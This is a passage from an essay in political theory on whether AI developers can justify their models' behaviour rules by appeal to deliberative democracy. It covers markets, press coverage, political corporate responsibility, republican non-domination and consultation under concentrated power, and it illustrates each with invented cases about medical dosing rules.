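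Michael Jensen, a political scientist, rejects this kind of criticism in a conference paper, *Bringing the System Back in*. He argues that people form many of their political opinions in everyday conversation, where the standards of a mini-public would be out of place because these conversations depend on personal relationships. Nobody should fault two friends at dinner for failing to present balanced evidence. Jensen also argues that democracy involves a capacity to steer, so an observer can tell whether deliberation is democratic only by looking at the whole system. That is a reason to look at the system, but not a reason to look only at the system. The argument also does little to defend a company whose rules the public cannot steer.

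Owen and Smith's alternative also has a gap. They would ask how far citizens can and will adopt a "deliberative stance", approaching one another as people do in deliberation even when they have no decision to make. Dennis Thompson, another co-author of the Manifesto, pointed out to them that citizens could do this everywhere and still have no effect on any decision. A society with less citizen deliberation might have a government that responds to it better. Owen and Smith accept the point and conclude that a good system must connect the places where citizens deliberate to the places that hold decision-making power.

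### Pauline Hanson and the problem of function

Pauline Hanson is a populist Australian politician whose rhetoric was often extreme. Dryzek used her to show that a speaker's intentions don't determine how a speech affects the wider system. He acknowledged that she had little commitment to deliberative norms and was not averse to racial stereotyping. Yet he judged that, on balance, her activities made the polity more deliberative, because outlooks that people had taken for granted or pushed to the margins became distinct enough for their holders to engage with one another. He made a similar point about sectarian rhetoric in Northern Ireland before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998.

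Owen and Smith accept that rhetoric like Hanson's may be a sign that some voters feel excluded, and that a democracy benefits from knowing this. But Dryzek makes a stronger claim, that the rhetoric itself can improve the system. Owen and Smith reply that Hanson's rhetoric was regularly racist and often targeted vulnerable groups, which damaged those groups' standing as free and equal members of the public. A theorist who counts such rhetoric as a contribution has to weigh that wrong against a benefit to everybody else's debate, and so treats the targets as a means to other people's deliberation.

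Dryzek's evidence for the benefit is also thin. He wrote only that the newly distinct outlooks "could have allowed for their engagement in the public sphere", and admitted that the actual exchange was not always healthy. So the benefit was still partly hypothetical after the insult had happened.

Dryzek does have a safeguard. Following Thompson, he says that not every practice in a deliberative democracy has to be deliberative, but that every practice should receive a deliberative justification at some point. That justification is supposed to come through meta-deliberation, the system's examination of itself. But Dryzek also regards deep and widespread reflection of this kind as rare, and associates it mostly with constitutional crises, so an ordinary offensive speech will probably never be examined this way. In later work, Hayley Stevenson and Dryzek concede that their approach risks being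 "too forgiving" of non-deliberative acts, and they advise analysts not to be too quick to find good consequences in them. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify when analysts should stop excusing such acts.

Mansbridge and her co-authors saw the same danger in 2012. They warned that without criteria for judging when non-deliberative behavior helps, theorists would repeat the mistake of old-style functionalism, in which "everything can be seen as, in one way or another, contributing to the system". Functionalist sociologists explained social practices by what the practices did for society as a whole. The method was hard to refute because an inventive observer can find a useful effect for almost anything.

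The Manifesto tries to avoid this with an example about disruptive, barely civil protests by the radical left or the Tea Party, a conservative movement in the United States. Such protests might help the system if they voice a minority opinion that the public has long ignored or bring better information into the debate. The analyst would have to weigh the inequalities the protesters redress against any chilling effect on other people's speech, in both the short and long run. A researcher could investigate these effects and find that the protests did more harm than good, so it is unfair to say that the Manifesto excuses everything.

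Owen and Smith still find the systemic view's criteria too weak to guide a judgment, because they don't say how much a bad part should count against a good whole. Amy Gutmann and Thompson had made the same objection to Mansbridge's 1999 essay. Owen and Smith want anyone who defends a non-deliberative act to show that it was preferable to a more deliberative one, not just that it had a good effect, and to explain when departures from deliberation are legitimate. They briefly propose that every part of the system should normally meet a "deliberative minimum".

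Archon Fung, who also co-wrote the Manifesto, had already supplied a rule of the right kind. He argued that oppressed and disenfranchised people can be justified in acting unreasonably, and that the more adversity they face, the further they may depart from deliberative norms. This answers much of the functionalism objection, because whether an act is justified then depends on who is acting and in what circumstances, as well as on its effects. The rule would give a large AI company very little license to depart from those norms, since the company already has the power to decide.

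*What is a deliberative system?* finds two incompatible accounts of a system's "function" in the literature. On a functionalist reading, a deliberative system sustains itself and has goals that don't depend on anyone's intentions. On an interpretive reading, the system is the product of what the people in it believe and do. The functionalist reading makes a unilateral decision easier to excuse, because the decision-maker can pass for one component among many in a system with its own goals. The interpretive reading keeps attention on the people who made the decision and could explain it.

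### Adding up capacity

Dryzek recommends building a society's "deliberative capacity". Owen and Smith object that he measures this capacity for the system as a whole, so the total can be high even when the capacity is very unequally distributed.

Suppose a researcher could score how well three groups of equal size are able to take part in public argument, on a scale from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

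| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Society B | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 |

Society B has the higher total and would count as the better deliberative system, although its third group can barely take part. Owen and Smith compare this to John Rawls's objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Rawls argued that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. A person may sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but when the gain goes to somebody else, the loser is not compensated.

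The same problem affects mutual respect. A society could become more respectful on average while treating one minority with more contempt than before.

Dryzek could reply that a good system must represent every discourse, meaning every shared way of understanding an issue, so Group 3's outlook would still be heard. But a discourse can be represented without the people who hold it taking part. An eloquent member of Group 1 might explain Group 3's outlook perfectly to a parliamentary committee, and the members of Group 3 would be no better able to argue for themselves or to correct the explanation. Owen and Smith's ideal requires that citizens be able to see themselves as co-authoring, as equals, the rules they live under. Owen and Smith would therefore give priority to an equal distribution, and would give people who stood to lose from an unequal one some power over whether it was adopted,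 such as a qualified veto.

The Manifesto is better protected, because its democratic function requires inclusion on equal terms and its ethical function requires mutual respect. Society B would do badly on both. Owen and Smith reply that if every part of the system has to show respect, much of the partisan rhetoric that the Manifesto tolerates would be ruled out. If only the system as a whole has to show it, total respect might be highest when a few groups are actively disrespected. The Manifesto could accept the stricter option and make an exception for the oppressed, as Fung does, but would then have to give up some of its more striking examples. The objection therefore succeeds against any version of the theory that judges a system by a total, but a version that checks how each group fares could survive it.

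Some practical defenses of the systemic view also rely on totals. Critics object that voters are too ignorant, apathetic or partisan to deliberate. Defenders reply that, in a system, experts and ordinary citizens check one another, partisanship provokes discussion, and people who ignore one issue may deliberate about another. They conclude that the ideal remains relevant as long as the overall level of deliberation rises. This is a good answer to anyone who expects every citizen to study every question, but a poor one to Owen and Smith, because the overall level can rise while the same people are left out each time.

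### Can the theory do without the word?

Goodin (2018), in *If Deliberation is Everything, Maybe it's Nothing*, accepts that deliberative democrats stretched their concept. He observes that later versions of the ideal often look more like a struggle to strike a deal among people who are not particularly free or equal. Theorists made these changes to make the model more deliberative, more democratic or more realistic, and Goodin thinks a systems approach can fix the problem by achieving all three aims in different places. But this works only if virtues found in separate places add up to the virtue of the whole, an assumption that Owen and Smith dispute.

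A simpler reply relies on the grammar of "deliberative". *Deliberative Systems*, a later chapter with the same title as the 2012 volume, applies the adjective to systems and treats deliberation as only one of several ways of communicating in a democracy. A protest can then belong to a deliberative system without being deliberation, just as a drummer can belong to a tuneful band without playing the tune. This answers the crudest form of the charge that the systemic view stretches "deliberation" too far. However, the chapter leaves open what makes a system deliberative, and argues that any answer should consider power, especially power over the agenda.

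Warren eventually wanted to move away from models and start from the problems a democratic system has to solve, asking which practices, such as deliberation or voting, solve them. Owen and Smith sketch a similar program of studying deliberation within democratic systems. Theorists would then no longer need what Scudder (2023) calls "intellectual gymnastics" in *Deliberative Democracy, More than Deliberation* to show that every useful practice makes a system more deliberative.

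Scudder agrees that theorists should stop doing this, but wants to keep the deliberative model. Scudder argues that the model defends the practice of deliberation, but that its main contribution is to explain what democracy means in a large society whose members disagree deeply, and so to supply criteria for judging any political practice. A theorist can then admit that deliberation has weaknesses and that a strike or a vote sometimes serves democracy better, without calling the strike deliberation or abandoning the theory.

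This avoids concept stretching, because "deliberation" keeps its narrow meaning. It doesn't settle Owen and Smith's objection about passive citizens, because the answer now depends on the criteria. If they require free and equal citizens to justify rules to one another, Goodin's sequence fails to meet them, whether or not it is called deliberation. If they require only that decisions respond to the right reasons, the original problem comes back.

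A developer that described press debate, user choices and surveys as public deliberation would be using the term loosely. The warnings from 2008 and 2010 are enough to rule out that use, and careful systemic theorists would reject it too. A more cautious developer might call these things inputs and say that its own staff did the deliberating. Some versions of the theory come close to accepting that, but the objections about passive citizens and unequal capacity still apply to those versions. Owen and Smith claim only that it is up to systemic theorists to produce better criteria, not that they are unable to do so.

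## Can markets, media and companies count as parts of a deliberative system?

A developer can avoid misusing the word "deliberation" by claiming only that the market, the press and the company itself are parts of a deliberative system, whether or not any of them deliberates. The Manifesto's definition allows this. But as Mansbridge (2015) explains in *A Minimalist Definition of Deliberation*, the definition does not require every component to have a function, so something can belong to the system without contributing anything to it.

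### What buying or leaving a product communicates

In a 1986 essay, "The Market and the Forum", the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster contrasted choosing in a market with choosing in a political forum. A shopper who prefers pears to apples owes nobody an explanation, because the choice mainly affects the shopper, but a citizen who votes on a tax is also choosing for other people. Elster thought that this second kind of choice calls for public argument, which may change what people want. He also warned that people in the forum may agree out of conformity.

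Choosing an AI model is like choosing fruit only if the user alone bears the results. When an employer buys a model to screen job applications, the applicants bear them too. On Elster's reasoning, the purchase therefore can't settle whether the model's behavior rules are acceptable, even if the employer is happy with them.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can respond to a decline in quality. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit is quick and needs no conversation, but the seller has to guess what went wrong. Suppose 10,000 people cancel their subscriptions to an AI model in a month when the developer raised its price, a rival released a faster model, and a new rule made the model more willing to discuss medicines. Some may have left because of the rule, and others may have liked the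 rule but left because of the price. To find out, the developer could send them a questionnaire, but it would then be relying on voice.

Hirschman also noticed that exit sometimes produces no signal. If competing products share the same fault, dissatisfied customers may switch between them, so that each company gains about as many customers as it loses. Two AI developers with nearly identical rules could both have steady sales and many users who dislike the rules. Exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality, and who would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave. But companies take a complaint more seriously when the person making it could leave. A market with real alternatives may therefore help users to be heard, even though their purchases don't show what they want.

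Sales figures also weight people by what they pay. Here is an invented set of customers who disagree about whether a model should suggest doses:

| Customers | Monthly payment | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital chain | $200,000 | Loosen the rule |
| 5,000 individual subscribers | $100,000 in total | Keep the rule |
| 100,000 users of the free version | $0 | Keep the rule |

A developer guided by current revenue would loosen the rule, because one customer outweighs 105,000. It might give the free users some weight as future subscribers, but only by forecasting their spending. Patients who never use the product don't appear in the table. Mansbridge holds that a democratic system must not systematically exclude any citizens without a strong justification that those excluded could reasonably accept. Not having paid is a normal reason to withhold a product from someone, but a poor reason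 to ignore them when the product affects them.

Customers also influence a company differently from people who argue with it. Mansbridge illustrates the difference with ways of getting someone to leave a room. She could point out a fire in the corner, threaten the person with a gun, or carry the person out. Only the first is persuasion, and the ideal of deliberation permits only persuasion. She finds a fourth method, inducement (offering to make the person better off), hard to classify because rewards and penalties can be hard to tell apart. A developer that changes a rule to win back subscribers is responding to money, and may never have considered whether their reasons were good.

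A defender of markets could answer with one of Mansbridge's own examples. In the United States in the late 1960s, groups of feminist activists talked mostly among themselves and produced many new ideas, some of them unworkable. Other women then picked out the ideas they could use at home or at work. This selection was more like shopping than debate, and neither it nor the activists' talk came close to the standards of good deliberation. Mansbridge still credits both with helping to create a larger deliberative system, because they led to arguments in which many citizens listened to one another and weighed what each side put forward. Switching AI models rarely leads to such arguments. An organized boycott sometimes does, since its leaders have to publish a demand and defend it.

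It is therefore more accurate to treat purchases as evidence that deliberators might use, or as part of the conditions in which they deliberate. Owen and Smith roughly agree. They want researchers to study whether consumption practices help or hinder citizens in reasoning together as equals, but they do not count those practices as deliberation.

### When press coverage carries reasons

Newspapers and broadcasters have a stronger claim than markets to be part of a deliberative system, because their coverage can contain arguments. The Manifesto lists the media among the places where political work gets done in a democracy. Whether particular coverage does that work depends on its content and on who has to respond to it.

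In another invented case, a newspaper reports that a model recommended a standard dose to a patient whose kidneys could not clear the drug. The reporter prints the exchange and asks a pharmacist what the model should have asked the patient first. The people who write the model's rules now have a fault they can check and a possible repair. Over the next week, 200 outlets run a shorter version under headlines about dangerous robot doctors, and 300 more reprint the developer's announcement of its health features. A media-monitoring service would count 501 articles, but only the first gave the rule-writers a reason they could act on. The developer would be wrong to cite all 501 as evidence of public debate, because 300 of them reprint its own announcement.

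Repetition still has some value. *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy* (Buhmann and Fieseler, 2023) applies the systemic view to the AI industry and argues that the mere possibility of a story growing can stop experts from keeping a problem to themselves. This is closer to a threat than to persuasion, since a company that fixes a fault because it fears the headlines may never have accepted the argument. The patient with bad kidneys benefits either way, but a company moved only by fear of headlines has little reason to fix a similar fault that no journalist has found.

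Buhmann and Fieseler also see limits to what journalists can do. Reporters investigate an algorithm only when the case is big enough to attract them, as happened with software used in criminal justice. People without an organization behind them find it hard to get coverage. So the press is likely to report dramatic failures better than slow or scattered ones, such as a model that gives slightly worse answers to people who write in a second language. A developer that hears no complaints about such a fault can't infer that the public has considered and approved it.

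### Companies in the Manifesto, and in elite governance

The passage of the Manifesto that lists the media also mentions "private and non-profit institutions", along with schools, foundations, legislatures and courts. A company could quote this phrase accurately, but the passage, which Owen and Smith reproduce, is about the decisions and policies that democracies adopt, and it includes private institutions as contributors to those public decisions. A developer that invokes public debate to justify its own rule reverses this relationship by treating the public as a contributor to a private decision. Nothing in the passage implies that public debate can make a private decision legitimate in this way.

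A company can more easily argue that it belongs to a deliberative system by appealing to how the system's boundary is drawn. Mansbridge says that an issue can set the boundary if a particular "state or society" will decide it. How AI models should behave is arguably an issue that a society has to settle, and an account of who influences the answer would be useless without the developers. However, Owen and Smith object that this approach leaves unclear how far a deliberative system extends and how it interacts with other systems, including the economic one. The theory gives an analyst little guidance on whether to place a company inside the boundary or treat it as an outside influence on the debate.

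A business can be a useful part of a deliberative system without making decisions for the public. Mansbridge counts coffeehouses and bookstores among the places where the activists of the 1960s developed their ideas, but nobody would say that this gave the owners a right to decide how women should live.

The political scientist Yannis Papadopoulos gives a different reason for including companies. His chapter in the same volume as the Manifesto, *On the embeddedness of deliberative systems* (2012), is subtitled "why elitist innovations matter more". Democratic theorists have paid much attention to mini-publics, which often have weak links both to the wider public and to the people in power. Meanwhile, officials, experts and organized interests settle a good deal of policy among themselves in committees, agencies and networks. These bodies may deliberate quite well, since their members know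 the subject and meet out of public view. But voters seldom know who sits on them, and the members answer mainly to one another.

A theory that left out elite bodies, or a company that writes the rules for a widely used AI model, would miss much of the real decision-making. But this is only a reason to examine the company. Papadopoulos claims in the title that elite bodies matter more, and one can accept that while thinking they are hard to justify.

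### From corporate responsibility to distributed deliberation

Buhmann and Fieseler go further than any of these theorists and give AI companies a positive role. They start from political corporate social responsibility (political CSR), an approach in business ethics associated with Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo. Ordinary corporate social responsibility concerns what a company owes society beyond making a profit and obeying the law. Scherer and Palazzo observed that multinational companies often operate where governments cannot or will not regulate them, and that some already help provide public goods or set standards. They concluded that companies should join public authorities and civil society in deliberating about the rules.

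In a 2008 passage that Edward and Willmott quote, Scherer and Palazzo also require companies to submit their growing power to "democratic processes of control and legitimacy". Without that condition, political CSR would be a theory of why companies should have more political influence. In *Going Political*, Ferraro (2019) wants to use deliberative ideas to redesign corporate governance, but acknowledges that the debate on corporate responsibility has not changed how companies are run. Their governance is still based on agency theory, which treats managers as agents of the shareholders and focuses mainly on keeping them loyal.

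*Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, a later review of the field by Scherer, Rasche and colleagues, identified a gap in research on how big data technologies affect business and society. Buhmann and Fieseler see their own work as filling that gap. They think AI needs special treatment because outsiders have trouble seeing how it works, and they distinguish three causes. Companies may keep a system secret on purpose, to protect user data or to avoid regulation ("strategic opacity"). Experts may understand a system that laypeople can't follow ("expert opacity"). And sometimes the developers themselves can't tell why a system behaves as it does or how it will affect society over time ("true opacity"). Public deliberation is then hard to organize, because the engineers know things that other participants need, and citizens who live with the system know things about its effects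 that the engineers don't.

Buhmann and Fieseler respond by dividing the work among three kinds of venue, none of which could meet all the standards of deliberation alone:

| Venue | Participants | Main focus | Hierarchy among participants | Role of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert discourse | Selected for competence | Technical | Flat | Proactive |
| Mini-publics | A sample of citizens | Technical and moral | Flat | None |
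| Public sphere | Open to all | Moral | Steep | Passive |

The experts evaluate AI systems and propose policies, as well as practical tools for applying ethical principles to design. The public sphere supplies scrutiny, reports of new problems, and resistance to systems people find objectionable. The mini-publics, which stand between the two, translate technical findings for non-experts, draw media attention to hidden issues, and ask whether the division of labor is defensible, which is a form of meta-deliberation.

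The disputed rule about doses shows how this might work. Engineers from several developers would meet pharmacologists and test how often the models make dangerous errors. A panel of citizens, with no company employees on it, would turn the results into questions that other people can debate, such as whether a model that makes one serious error in 5,000 conversations may advise someone who has no doctor. Patients and pharmacists would then report what happened in practice, and the experts would have to reconsider their findings. Nobody would need to understand everything, and the panel would give citizens an explanation that did not come from the companies.

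Buhmann and Fieseler's model requires the process to continue after a product's release, because a single check misses problems that emerge in use. Following the political theorist Alfred Moore, they also require that outsiders be able to contest the experts' conclusions and withdraw their support. They adopt Moore's proposal for how a closed group of experts could earn trust. A majority would have to vote for the group's conclusion, and those who voted against it would have to confirm that the group had taken their objections seriously. A citizen who couldn't judge the technical evidence could at least check whether the dissenters felt they had been heard fairly.

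Some of the safeguards are weaker than they look. Buhmann and Fieseler want to keep the industry out of mini-publics "wherever possible", but their examples include think tanks, interest groups and groups convened by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association. Such groups aren't samples of ordinary citizens, and engineers' associations include people who work for technology companies. Calling them mini-publics also stretches a concept, which matters because the mini-publics' independence protects the public from the industry's framing.

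The flat hierarchy among experts is also doubtful, since Buhmann and Fieseler assume that knowledge of AI is equally distributed in these venues. A university pharmacologist may know as much science as a developer's staff, but only the staff can see the training data, the unreleased tests and the internal complaints. If the staff choose what to show, the company can steer the discussion without winning an argument. A remedy would have to include a right of access to the evidence, and someone would have to be able to compel the company to provide it.

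Buhmann and Fieseler acknowledge several difficulties with their model. Companies have an interest in keeping their information advantages, and openness could help competitors. A company may also find it easier to hold a dialogue than to stop doing what people object to, and may use the impossibility of full transparency as an excuse for explaining very little. The mini-publics might displace wider public criticism, a danger that the philosopher Cristina Lafont has called "deliberative elitism". Mansbridge similarly reports that government-sponsored citizens' juries in British health policy weakened advocacy groups that had been good at mobilizing people and gathering information. No venue in the model easily accommodates those who cannot argue for themselves, such as infants and future generations.

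They answer the charge of ethics washing by arguing that companies often adopt a responsible practice for show at first and in substance later. They also think the opacity of AI will eventually push companies toward openness, because a company that can't fully explain its system needs other people's knowledge to manage it. Both predictions are reasonable, but the article is theoretical and doesn't test them, and a company might equally find that adopting a practice for show is enough.

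### Are companies fit to deliberate, and to whom do they answer?

Sabadoz and Singer (2017), in *Talk Ain't Cheap*, question whether a company is the right kind of place for deliberation, even when it is sincere. They examine Starbucks' 2015 "Race Together" campaign, which encouraged baristas to write those words on customers' cups and start conversations about race. The writing on cups stopped after about a week, amid widespread mockery. Sabadoz and Singer treat the company's commitment as real, which makes the case more instructive than a cynical campaign would have been.

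It went wrong because an hourly employee was opening a conversation that management wanted, with a customer who was paying and perhaps late for work. Neither could speak as freely as two citizens in a public meeting. Sabadoz and Singer think the problem is general, and that profit-making companies are predictably hostile settings for deliberation. One reason, from Habermas's social theory, is that money and chains of command let large organizations coordinate people without first getting them to agree. This is efficient because the employees don't have to be persuaded.

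This objection doesn't defeat the systemic view as a whole, because the system can use a part that deliberates badly. Parliaments, for example, have party discipline. The objection does more damage to the cautious developer who says that the company's own staff did the deliberating, because that defence depends heavily on whether employees can press concerns that would cost the company money.

Other scholars reply that political CSR has set the standard too high. Dawkins (2021), in *Varieties of Deliberation*, draws partly on the study of labor relations and would give more weight to useful contributions than to reciprocity and charity between the parties. Brand, Blok and Verweij (2019), in *Stakeholder Dialogue as Agonistic Deliberation*, look at talks between companies and campaign groups and propose an ideal that has room for conflict and self-interest. These proposals describe companies'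 behavior much more accurately than the ideal of a disinterested search for agreement does, but they move back toward the bargaining that Steiner refused to call deliberation. And unlike a union, which can usually call a strike if talks fail, people who object to an AI developer's rules often have nothing comparable to withhold.

Moriarty and Hussain (2018), in *Accountable to Whom*, object to the role that political CSR gives companies. They distinguish "functionaries", who must answer to the democratic reasoning of the people affected, from "supervising authorities", who can hold others to account. Scherer and Palazzo's model of political CSR brings companies into public deliberation to reduce a democratic deficit. Moriarty and Hussain argue that the model makes companies into supervising authorities and so fails to address the deficit. They would exclude companies from any policymaking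 role, and admit only political campaign groups and other organizations that meet a standard of representativeness.

The objection applies to part of Buhmann and Fieseler's model. In expert discourse, company staff help evaluate AI systems and propose the policies that will govern them, so they are partly judging their own employers' products. Buhmann and Fieseler reply that an AI industry that stayed out of politics would be a greater threat to responsible innovation, because regulators and citizens need its knowledge.

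But companies can share what they know without helping to decide. A court can hear an engineer's testimony about a collapsed bridge without putting the engineer's employer on the jury. Moriarty and Hussain's proposal seems compatible with requiring developers to give evidence, answer questions and open their records, so the need for expertise is no reason to reject it. A weakness of the proposal is that campaign groups have donors and causes of their own, and somebody would have to decide which of them really represent the people affected. Scherer and Palazzo's whole approach also faces a practical objection. ICCSR's *Expanding the Sphere of Political CSR* (2012), a University of Nottingham blog post, argues that scholars of political CSR have focused on an idea about governing multinationals that is currently unrealistic. If companies won't submit to democratic control, they can still use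 the vocabulary of a theory that assumes they will.

### Being a part and having authority

In a trial about a bridge, the engineer who testifies, the reporter in the gallery and the company that owns the bridge are all parts of the trial. The verdict may depend on any of them, but none has the authority to deliver it. People and organizations are parts of a system because of what they contribute or affect, which an observer can establish by looking at how the system works. To establish that one of them has authority, the observer has to find out who granted it, for what purpose, and who can take it away.

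Dryzek's term "empowered space" can blur this difference, because a developer's policy team might fit the description. But the team would fit because it has power, and so would a company that seized control of a town's water supply. Dryzek's scheme also requires an empowered space to be accountable to public space, a requirement the company would not face if it were only a participant.

Private companies can have public authority. In Great Britain, private garages carry out the official test of whether older cars are roadworthy. A government agency authorizes each garage, sets the standard, hears appeals from motorists and can withdraw the authorization. The garage is also part of a wider debate about road safety, since its mechanics see which faults are common and may tell a journalist or a member of parliament. However long it takes part in that debate, only the agency's authorization gives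 it the right to issue certificates.

The same garage sets its own opening hours without asking anyone. A developer might say that its behavior rules are like those hours, a matter the law leaves to the business. That position is consistent, but the developer would then have to defend the rules on their merits and in its own name. It could not also present them as rules the public supports, because it would need to name who authorized it, and customers, journalists and its own staff had no authority to do so.

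## Is listening to the public enough if the developer keeps the final say?

Suppose a developer wants advice on how its model should suggest doses of medicine. It invites 200 patients, pharmacists and doctors to spend a weekend discussing this, and they recommend that the model ask about kidney problems before suggesting any dose. Their reasons persuade the company, which rewrites the rule and tells the public accurately who advised it and who decided. Two years later, a new chief executive finds that the kidney question annoys users and removes it from the rule.

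For two years the participants had real influence, and nobody used their participation to make a decision look more legitimate than it was. But they could not stop the company from removing the question from the rules. According to the objection from power, the arrangement was therefore faulty from the start, and would have been even if the company had never removed the question.

### The kindly master

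The objection comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy dating back to ancient Rome. Republicans think people are unfree if somebody could rule them at will, even if that person never does. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, calls the ideal "freedom as non-domination" and compares it with two rivals. For Thomas Hobbes, people are unfree when something stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that prisoners could then free themselves by learning to like prison. He thought a choice was free only if every option was open, including those the person didn't want. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to close any of those options.

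| View | What makes a choice unfree | A prisoner who has come to like prison | A slave whose master never interferes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Something blocks the option the person prefers | Free | Free |
| Berlin | Other people interfere with any of the options | Unfree | Free |
| Pettit | Someone else has control over any of the options, used or unused | Unfree | Unfree |

The standard republican example is a slave with a kindly master. The slave may spend every day as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Pettit says the master has "standby" control. Pettit sees the same relationship between workers and a person or company that can fire them whenever it wants.

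The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry gives the example of a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and so avoids more and more punishment. His life improves, but it would be odd to say that he is becoming free. On the republican view, a change in the law or in his dependence on the master would free him. The aim is to reduce the master's power over him, which improving the master's character doesn't do.

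Republicans call the master's power "arbitrary", meaning uncontrolled. Even a master with fixed habits can have arbitrary power in this sense. Republicans disagree about what kind of control would be enough. Some say that effective rules, known to everyone concerned, make power non-arbitrary. Others say that the people under the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Pettit gives an example of this second kind of control. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions.

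Domination also comes in degrees. On Pettit's account, the degree depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the powerful party to interfere. A developer that could change a rule only after a public fight has less arbitrary power than one that could change it unnoticed.

### Do developers dominate anyone?

Unlike a slave owner, a company that writes rules for a chatbot has power over a product, which isn't automatically power over people. Pettit counts three ways of hindering a choice: removing an option, penalizing it, or misleading the person about it. An offer that people are free to refuse only adds to their options. So a developer that withdraws a helpful feature seems to leave its users no less free than they were before the feature existed, unless they have come to depend on it.

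The charge is more serious when a rule governs what the model tells people. A model that never mentioned a cheaper drug would misrepresent a patient's options, and the patient might not find out. It is also serious when someone else makes a person go through the model to get something they need. A job applicant whose letter a model rejects has lost an option, though the employer who chose the model shares the responsibility. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas's thesis on AI in sectors such as healthcare, traces developers' domination of end-users to three sources: who holds the power to decide, the technical limits of the systems, and the social structures that favor developers.

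*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) makes a similar case about social media and advertising algorithms. Hamilton uses an earlier definition from Pettit, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. TikTok's Chinese owner, for instance, could promote or hide content in the United States without answering to the American public. Hamilton acknowledges that recent research has eased some fears about algorithms radicalizing people, but holds that the power to influence people is objectionable even when nobody uses it.

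One of Hamilton's less convincing examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. Hamilton calls this domination, even though the advertisers aren't trying to spoil it. Yet Hamilton also says, following Pettit, that interference is unjust only when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices.

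Hamilton's closest case to behavior rules involves OpenAI. Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and the company cut off his access to end the bid. Hamilton allows that this may have been a reasonable decision, but objects that a company made it alone, although it concerned who could stand in an election. That objection holds even if the company decided well, just as people can object to having a master even if he is kind.

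### Participation on the developer's terms

In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue that consulting the people a company affects is not enough if the company keeps the final say. They compare the developer to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects are treated well today but have no guarantee that this will continue. Participation has no "teeth" if the developer can exclude participants at any moment or choose which of their suggestions to consider.

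In the invented medical case, the company decided who counted as a relevant participant, how to use their advice, and whether it had taken that advice seriously. A pharmacist it had not invited had no way to join. Next time, the company could invite people more likely to agree with it, or not invite anyone.

Maas and Moreno Inglés take their standard from Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 described citizen participation as a ladder. On the bottom rungs, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, officials consult people but give their views little weight. On the top rungs, citizens share the final decision or control it. The medical weekend belongs somewhere in the middle, although its advice carried more weight than Arnstein would have expected.

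They add that people need to be able to refuse a system altogether, which is rarely an option. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) similarly observes that most participatory AI projects take the technology as given and ask only for small improvements. The company in the medical case asked how its model should suggest doses, so even a unanimous group would have had to go beyond that question to say that the model shouldn't suggest them.

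Maas and Moreno Inglés go slightly too far when they say that voluntary participation leaves the distribution of power exactly as it was. Once the company has published the recommendation and the reasons for it, deleting the kidney question becomes more embarrassing, because pharmacists can point to the document and ask what has changed. On Pettit's account, that added embarrassment makes the company's power a little less arbitrary. But the embarrassment is small if few people notice the deletion, and the company can avoid it altogether by not publishing the next recommendation.

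They also think better consultations can't be enough, because developers' power over others comes partly from owning the computing power and other assets that AI requires. Even if a company invites the public to discuss a rule, the owners of those assets still determine which models exist.

### Real consultation under undivided power

China offers a precedent for consultation that changes decisions without changing who holds power. *Authoritarian Deliberation* (He and Warren, 2011) argued that Chinese politics had come to combine concentrated power with many kinds of deliberative practice. Warren also co-wrote the Manifesto, so he had no reason to be hostile to deliberation.

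The two political scientists can speak of "authoritarian deliberation" without contradiction because they separate deliberation from democracy. By deliberation they mean influence through persuasion, without threats or payments. Democracy gives the people affected by decisions powers such as votes and rights. Rulers can therefore invite persuasion, learn from it and use it to win approval, while keeping the power to decide. This sense of "deliberation" is looser than an exchange among equals, because villagers and party officials aren't equals, though the villagers may well treat one another as equals during the discussion.

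In 2005, the Chinese township of Zeguo, in the city of Wenling, had a list of infrastructure projects that would have cost about 136 million yuan, but only about 40 million to spend. According to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, local officials decided which projects to fund by using a one-day Deliberative Poll, in which a sample of residents discusses an issue before answering questions about it. He and Warren (2017), in *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, report that the process was so popular that it became a permanent institution. They also describe the city of Haining, where people who petition the government can choose a citizens' jury from a pool of 100, and the organizers must release the jurors' votes on the spot.

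Meanwhile, the authorities were tightening control, and Xi Jinping reversed much of the liberalization of earlier decades after becoming the Communist Party's leader in 2012. Yet He and Warren counted 1,476 official documents on public hearings in 2016, up from 193 in 2001, though below 1,833 in 2010, the peak among the years they list. Document counts are a crude measure of consultation, but these show no sign that it collapsed as control increased. Political elites still chose which issues people could discuss, and at what level of government.

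He and Warren suggest several reasons why an authoritarian government would consult, and some of them would appeal to a company too. Consultation gives decision-makers information that subordinates might keep from them, and it channels complaints into places where officials can manage them. When a decision will hurt somebody, it also lets an official say "we decide" instead of "I decide" and so share the responsibility. He and Warren regard this as legitimate political cover. It differs from laundering if the citizens really helped decide, but an official who chose the agenda and the options must still answer for those choices.

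The comparison between a state and a company is imperfect, because a developer's power is much milder in several respects. A developer can't imprison its critics or ban its competitors, and journalists in a democracy can criticize it freely. It controls one product, while a state can interfere in every part of a citizen's life.

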